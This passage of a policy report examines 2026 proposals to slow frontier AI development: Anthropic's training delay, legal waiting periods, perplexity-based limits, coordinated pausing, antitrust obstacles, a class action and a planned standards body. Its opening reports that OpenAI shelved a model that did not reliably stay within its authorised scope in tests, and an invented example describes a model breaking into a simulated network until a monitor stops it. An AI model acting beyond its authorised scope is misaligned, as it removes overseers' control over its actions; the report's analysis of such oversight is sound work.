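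OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but does not estimate that cost. It also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In October, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the pause.

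#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had caused it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

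Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

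Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work once it judges the model safe to use internally.

Outsiders cannot directly confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from other work because a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful.

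The delay was also older than the headlines suggested, since Anthropic had disclosed in a share prospectus filed on 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches takes the disclosure as a sign that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but suspects that Anthropic later presented the delay as safety leadership for publicity. The second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. METR could settle part of the argument if its access covers training schedules and it publishes its findings.

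### A legal waiting period

Amodei does not think companies should regulate themselves. He wants a US federal law for developers at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies.
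- Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- More capable models would have to meet stricter safety and security standards.

An agency could also block dangerous models. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

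The waiting period is the most direct limit on pace. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. Suppose a company takes six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The company then builds four generations in 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 months. The table adds a wait before each generation.

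| Wait before each generation | Time for four generations | Time for the fourth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 14 days | 13.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 60 days | 19.1 months | 2.7 months |
| 90 days | 23.1 months | 3.7 months |

The wait slows development most when progress is fastest. A 90-day wait makes the first generation take about one and a half times as long and the fourth almost five times as long. In this example, the company could build any number of generations in less than a year without a wait, but ten generations would take at least two and a half years with a 90-day wait. Real delays would be shorter, since people could keep working with older models during the wait.

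The rule would also need a clear trigger. If it applies only to a large jump in capability, a company could avoid it by making many small ones. Ten successive improvements of 3 per cent compound to 34 per cent, but each might be too small to trigger a wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period would close this gap, but regulators would first need a way to measure capability.

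### Limits based on how well a model predicts

OpenAI proposed a joint slowdown on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. They would not cross a limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

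Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

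The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's scores and describes what its models could do at each level. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 made good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
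| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. This unpredictability supports a limit based on the score itself, because tests for specific dangers can miss an ability nobody thought to look for. But it also makes the limit hard to choose, since developers cannot tell from the scores in advance where the danger begins.

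Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

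#### Weaknesses of the measure

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. The most serious is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable but does not improve its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2 too, despite OpenAI's improvements in between.

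Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train and test on different data and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 90. Their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are then 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

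OpenAI's figures come from a private sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders therefore cannot check them. Embedded evaluators could help by running a secret test on each company's models, if the companies gave them access to the versions from before later training.

Another problem is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful or dangerous task. Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

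The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some text is impossible to predict. If that score is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, while going from 0.68 to 0.64 removes half. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

Perplexity has an advantage over limits on training compute because it also reflects progress from better methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track. It would work best alongside other limits and tests of finished models, and OpenAI proposes combining it with other evaluations.

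Publishing the scores also lets rivals see how far OpenAI has got, as Pachocki acknowledges. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Publishing the scores would help only if companies used them to agree on a limit, and OpenAI has not named one. It also does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but wants the law to set the limits, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers.

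### Six weeks compared with the gaps between companies

Amodei described Anthropic's delay as "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The table compares the delay and the longest proposed legal wait with those estimated gaps, with "a few months" counted as three.

| Gap | Length | Share taken up by six weeks | Share taken up by 90 days |
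|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies (Amodei) | 3 months | 46% | 99% |
| Behind the leaders, for open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 31% | 67% |
| Between Zhipu and Anthropic (Epoch) | 6 to 7 months | 20% to 23% | 42% to 49% |
| Between Chinese and American models (Amodei's upper figure) | 12 months | 12% | 25% |

The six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but it is too short for a typical Chinese rival to catch up. This assumes that the finished model would also be six weeks late. Anthropic would lose less time if its continuing research made up some of the delay, and more if the delay were extended.

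The delay looks much smaller next to the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Six weeks is about 12 per cent of a year. Even with the legal waiting period, gaining a year would take four to six generations of models, assuming companies lost the full 60 to 90 days each time.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, leads a ranking of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. OpenAI also published an essay on limits hours after Amodei's, but announced no new delay in it to match Anthropic's.

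These releases are not evidence that rivals exploited the delay. The rivals must have trained most of these models before November, and Amodei announced the delay only after the last one came out. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It has since paused further general releases of frontier models until it can better detect misuse. The disadvantage from the pretraining delay will become visible only in 2027, when Anthropic's next model comes out later than planned.

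Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. None of Anthropic's written promises required it to wait, and no competitor had agreed to do the same. But the delay is short, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. A company might accept such a delay and still refuse a longer one that would make it permanently lose its lead.

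### Objections to the proposals

#### The leaders would write the rules

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also says Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not face them. The waiting period might hurt the leaders most, because they are usually the first to build a much more capable model. The requirements for audits, risk reports and evaluators more clearly favour large companies. A combined cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the budget of an entrant with $100 million to spend. Independent auditors with published fees and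 fixed deadlines would reduce that advantage without exempting dangerous newcomers.

Amodei wants to keep state laws and liability, which also makes the plan harder to dismiss as self-serving. A company that wanted only protection would prefer a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

#### The steps are too weak

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. He argues that companies could write risk reports that technically comply with the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate one to guide its own decisions. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of their promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

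Amodei would address the weakness of voluntary measures by making them law. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. But in his essays he rejects stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would still object if every relevant country stopped too. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would recognise this in time.

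#### China would be left out, or left ahead

The second step of Amodei's plan covers only democratic countries, so it excludes China. In the third, he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Chinese developers could reasonably see this as a request to accept a permanent disadvantage. In race models, the resulting enmity would make the race more dangerous.

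After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei praised the channel. The channel could help each side avoid mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, but it does not oblige either to slow down.

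The opposite worry is that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions without losing its lead, and that it has other ways to slow China down. His own figures support the first claim for a limited time. If American companies lost 60 to 90 days with each generation of models and Chinese companies lost nothing, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations and a twelve-month lead after four to six.

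That calculation treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, but followers rely partly on the leaders' work, so they may slow down when the leaders do. Mowshowitz also doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they caught up. If Chinese progress did slow, the American lead would last longer than the calculation suggests. It would still shrink if China's own research improved, so American companies could not safely fix the length of their delays years in advance.

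## Agreements to pause and the antitrust law that may forbid them

Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay, because a company may always decide on its own to slow down. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop specified work when an agreed event occurs. None of them falls behind the others, so they could stop for longer. But competitors in the United States who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, even if their reasons are good.

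The prisoner's dilemma helps explain why. The payoff table for two racing firms also describes a cartel if "takes care" becomes "keeps prices high" and "races" becomes "cuts prices". Both firms do better if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law keeps firms in that dilemma because their customers benefit from it. A safety pause would let firms out of the dilemma as a cartel would, but to protect the public rather than at its expense. Firms may want either one, so their enthusiasm for a pause does not show that it is justified.

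### Coordinated pausing in five steps

The most developed plan for a pause comes from two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead summarises its five steps. The example in the table is invented.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Evaluators check frontier models for dangerous capabilities | A new model breaks into a simulated company network without help |
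| Pause | The developer stops further work on a model that fails | The company halts the model's training |
| Notify | Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models | Three rivals stop training models of about the same ability |
| Investigate | Researchers study the capability and look for ways to make it safe | They develop a monitor that detects and blocks the attacks |
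| Resume | Work restarts once models meet defined safety thresholds | The model fails to get past the monitor in repeated trials |

Notification turns separate company policies into a joint pause. Suppose four developers are working on similar models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test in any quarter. A developer that stops only for its own failures pauses in 10 per cent of quarters. If it also stops for the others' failures, it pauses in 34 per cent, and its own model has passed in about seven out of ten of those quarters. Stopping can still be sensible then, because its model may have the same ability as the one that failed without the developer having noticed.

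The scheme also gives developers an incentive to test leniently, because a failed test stops their own work. Outside testers would reduce that incentive. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. The tests and thresholds in Alaga and Schuett's scheme could determine when a pause starts and ends, but who makes the final decision depends on which of four versions the developers use.

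| Version | How a pause comes about |
|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each developer decides for itself and faces criticism if it carries on |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause when a model fails |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses |
| Legal compulsion | The law requires developers to test their models and to pause after a failure |

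### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the law only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms and benefits to competition. For a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, courts use the per se rule and condemn the agreement without examining its justification.

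A pause resembles a limit on output because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight think the choice of legal test would decide the case, and that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court regards as a bare restriction on output. They contrast a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view much more favourably.

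#### Limits on output

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about restrictions on televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output under the per se rule because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court judged the football restrictions under the rule of reason instead, because rival teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist, but it still struck the restrictions down.

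AI developers could not easily claim the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without an agreement with its rivals. Their better argument would be that courts have traditionally reserved automatic condemnation for familiar kinds of agreement, and a pause triggered by a failed safety test is new. Even if that argument succeeded, the developers would still have to win under the rule of reason.

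#### Safety as a defence

Defending an agreement to pause on safety grounds could be difficult because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided, in passing the Act, that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad in their profession.

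Under the rule of reason, therefore, only benefits to competition count. Developers could not win simply by showing that a pause had prevented a disaster. They might argue that customers buy more AI products when they trust them, or that a common test helps buyers compare models. Those arguments are stronger for a shared safety standard than for a pause, which limits customers' choices while it lasts.

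In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal under the per se rule, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But the engineers had also cited the safety of people outside the contract, such as anyone who crosses a badly built bridge, so developers would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger makes AI different.

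### The four versions in court

Pausing under public pressure carries the least legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements and each company decides on its own whether to pause. But the pressure may not work, since each company can resist it for as long as its rivals do.

A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk because the developers would be promising one another to withhold products. A court could treat that promise as an illegal limit on output without considering why they made it.

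Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend, because each developer has a contract with the auditor and none with its competitors. But a failure at one company would still stop work at another. If every developer signs because it expects the others to sign, a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the auditor as the hub.

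The auditor could avoid much of that problem by pausing only the developer whose own model failed. In the example with four developers, each would then pause in 10 per cent of quarters instead of 34 per cent. The auditor could warn the others and let each decide how to respond, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings now. However, a company could then ignore the warning and take the lead while its rival was paused.

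A statute that requires companies to pause removes the antitrust problem almost entirely, because a company that stops to obey the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

The two versions that depend on private commitments share a deeper problem because, as Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What it could show in court |
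|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A company will not stop if its rivals remain free to continue | The competitors made a deal |
| Notification | Rivals must know when to stop | They exchanged information about unreleased products |
| Verification | Each company needs evidence that the others have stopped | They knew the terms and monitored one another |
| Penalties | Cheating must cost more than it gains | They expected the deal to bind them |

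A contract that set penalties for breaking a pause would be a plaintiff's best evidence in an antitrust suit. It might also fail to deter cheating, because a court would be reluctant to enforce a contract it considered illegal. A company that broke the pause could then escape the penalty, and its rivals would know this before signing.

Companies could keep their understanding vague and leave out incriminating features such as checks and penalties, but each would then have little reason to believe that the others will comply. They would also still face some legal risk, since plaintiffs can try to prove an unwritten agreement from what executives say and do.

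### The class action over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money.

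The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of the services since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports as evidence. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and supportive replies the same day from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as the acceptance. For the confirmation, they cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days later that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

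The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July open letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They present it as a sign that coordination began months before the essay. But the letter asked governments to support an international effort, so it is weak evidence of a private deal. The complaint cites no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

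The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and they do not object if a company slows down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, adds the safety argument that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

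#### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The public statements show that the executives favoured a slower pace, but are less clear about whether anyone promised anything. Musk promised nothing, and Altman's commitment to outside evaluators does not limit output. By early December the companies had still not announced a common limit on pace. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows that three of the companies were talking privately. If the case reaches discovery, records of those talks would be an obvious thing to request.

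The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. It may be hard to prove that improvements reached subscribers more slowly, given November's flagship releases. Anthropic's postponed training run is a more plausible source of delay, but the plaintiffs would have to connect it to an agreement, and Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own precaution.

#### What the companies could lose

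The plaintiffs want a jury trial and treble damages, three times the loss they prove. If 30 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a jury decided that a six-month slowdown cost them a tenth of what they paid, their loss would be $360 million. The companies would then owe $1.08 billion, little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. However, Felstead warns that a company could also face years of litigation, further class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement decisions.

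The plaintiffs also want the court to forbid joint limits on development speed, computing power, training or release dates, according to Arab48. This order could matter more for safety than the money, because it would rule out most forms of coordinated pause by the four companies. Each company could still take its own precautions.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. As of 19 November, the judge had not yet decided whether the companies may agree to slow down, according to Legal 500's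 *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026).

### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his September essay, where he suggested that the US government could mediate safety discussions between companies "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin its safety work. Lehane also said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today.

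Both positions can be right, because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably exchange warnings or test one another's models under existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so such collaboration needs no exemption. The law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers it lawful to run joint tests and share information about threats, according to Legal 500, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. Altman therefore had good support if he meant joint safety work, but was taking a much larger risk if he meant a common limit on the pace of development.

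The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the law might forbid what they were planning, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait shows they intended to do it anyway. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption. But if a court accepts Amodei's request as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to raise its doubts in public.

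Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with such doubts, but said that none had asked as of 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go considerably further than the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

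### Possible legal routes

#### The law on joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage competitors to do research together. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example above, notification would reduce the damages from $1.08 billion to $360 million.

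The Act suits a joint laboratory that studies how to monitor AI agents or develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Holland & Knight say it offers only partial protection for pacing. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' sales or their other research, and a pause would restrict both. It could therefore cover the investigation step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but probably not the pause that gives developers time to investigate.

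#### Agency guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they consider lawful. They did this for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that companies sharing technical information about attacks and defences were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, provided they did not exchange information about prices, output or business plans. Woodward has said the department is considering whether to update this guidance for AI.

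Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the 2014 statement a useful model for sharing information about flaws, misuse and incidents. The statement is a poor model for a pause, because the pace of development and the timing of releases are much closer to the business plans that it told companies not to discuss. The article also advises collaborating companies to keep making their own decisions, which a binding pause would prevent.

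By June, the two agencies had also opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. Felstead wants any new guidelines to specify when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically. Companies could then design a pause to meet known conditions, although they would still have to show that it benefited competition.

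A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would suit the shared auditor, because lawyers could submit the auditor's contracts for review before anyone signed them. The department would have to respond quickly, because the models in question could be replaced before a six-month review ended.

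Guidance and letters are seriously limited because they describe only what the federal agencies intend to do. Judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them, and subscribers or state attorneys general can still sue. Even if the Justice Department had approved of the September statements in advance, the four subscribers could have filed the same case.

#### A narrow exemption

Only Congress can create a new exemption, which could protect companies from private lawsuits as well as federal ones. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world". He argued that they could use it to collude and stifle competition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also sceptical: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading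 companies could use both to keep out competitors.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can change its guidance more easily. But the experts were answering a general question about slowing or coordinating new capabilities, not judging a detailed scheme with outside tests and a fixed end.

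The risk of collusion is real even if the companies' fears are sincere. Suppose two leading developers each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from the other. If they agree to cancel both models, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers, who are left with the old products. Both companies gain even if the cancelled models would have been safe.

Competition from newcomers limits that gain. If a cheaper developer is only a few months behind, customers of the two paused companies can switch to it. A pause is most profitable for the leaders when something else keeps newcomers out, and Ferguson suspects this combination of a pause and a barrier to entry. The leaders could also try to force a newcomer to join the pause by jointly refusing to do business with it, but that boycott could also break antitrust law.

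An exemption could contain conditions that make collusion harder:

- Independent testers, not the companies, would decide when a pause begins.
- The pause would cover only work related to the dangerous capability.
- It would end after a fixed period unless a government agency renewed it.
- Companies could not discuss prices or customers.
- Any developer that met the safety requirements could take part on equal terms.

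These conditions would stop the companies from starting a pause whenever it suited them, though a pause would still benefit them commercially. The conditions would also make the exemption narrower than the one AI companies reportedly requested.

#### A legal duty to stop

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. Developers would not have to agree among themselves if Congress required them to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds. Hawley's objection to letting the companies collaborate would not apply, because the government would be making the decision. The plaintiffs in the class action say they do not oppose regulation.

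A statute could also cover newcomers that would never sign a voluntary agreement. It could apply the same threshold to every developer in the country, whatever those developers thought of the leaders' motives. Without a statute, the leaders must either pause while an entrant catches up or find a lawful way to make it stop too.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a limited duty of this kind, but each company's wait would depend only on its own model. To reproduce the notification step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the law would also need to let an agency tell other developers about a failed test and order them to pause similar work.

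In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass such a statute soon, and the prospects did not obviously improve in September, when President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. Trump later signed a voluntary safety accord with several of the companies, but it gives them no immunity, according to Legal 500. Until Congress acts, a company can safely promise the government or the public that it will pause when its own model fails a test, but it takes a legal risk by exchanging that promise with competitors.

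## An industry standards body and the White House accord

A joint safety standard carries less legal risk than a joint pause, because each company can still decide how fast to work. In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private body to set such standards. They and three other companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and audits. As described so far, neither arrangement limits the pace of development.

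### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had begun talking before Amodei published his September essay, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. They are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms.

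Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified that report.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who is planning it? | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI's public statement |
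| What is the model? | FINRA | OpenAI's public statement |
| What is its name? | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), tentatively | Unnamed sources |
| When will it start? | End of 2026 or early 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Will a government agency oversee it? | Not at first | Unnamed sources |
| How will it punish violations? | Unknown | No published account explains this |

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean. That could be useful for promises that depend on competitors, since someone other than the company making them could decide what counts as a "significant lead" or a comparable safeguard.

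The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some planners think it has too few resources. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. SAFA would probably need CAISI's help with those dangers.

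For chief executive, the planners have considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser. In late September the planners had not yet approached some of the people on their list, 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site.

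The companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 writes that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach consensus within the industry first. By early December, they apparently had not announced a launch or a chief executive.

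### Why brokers obey FINRA

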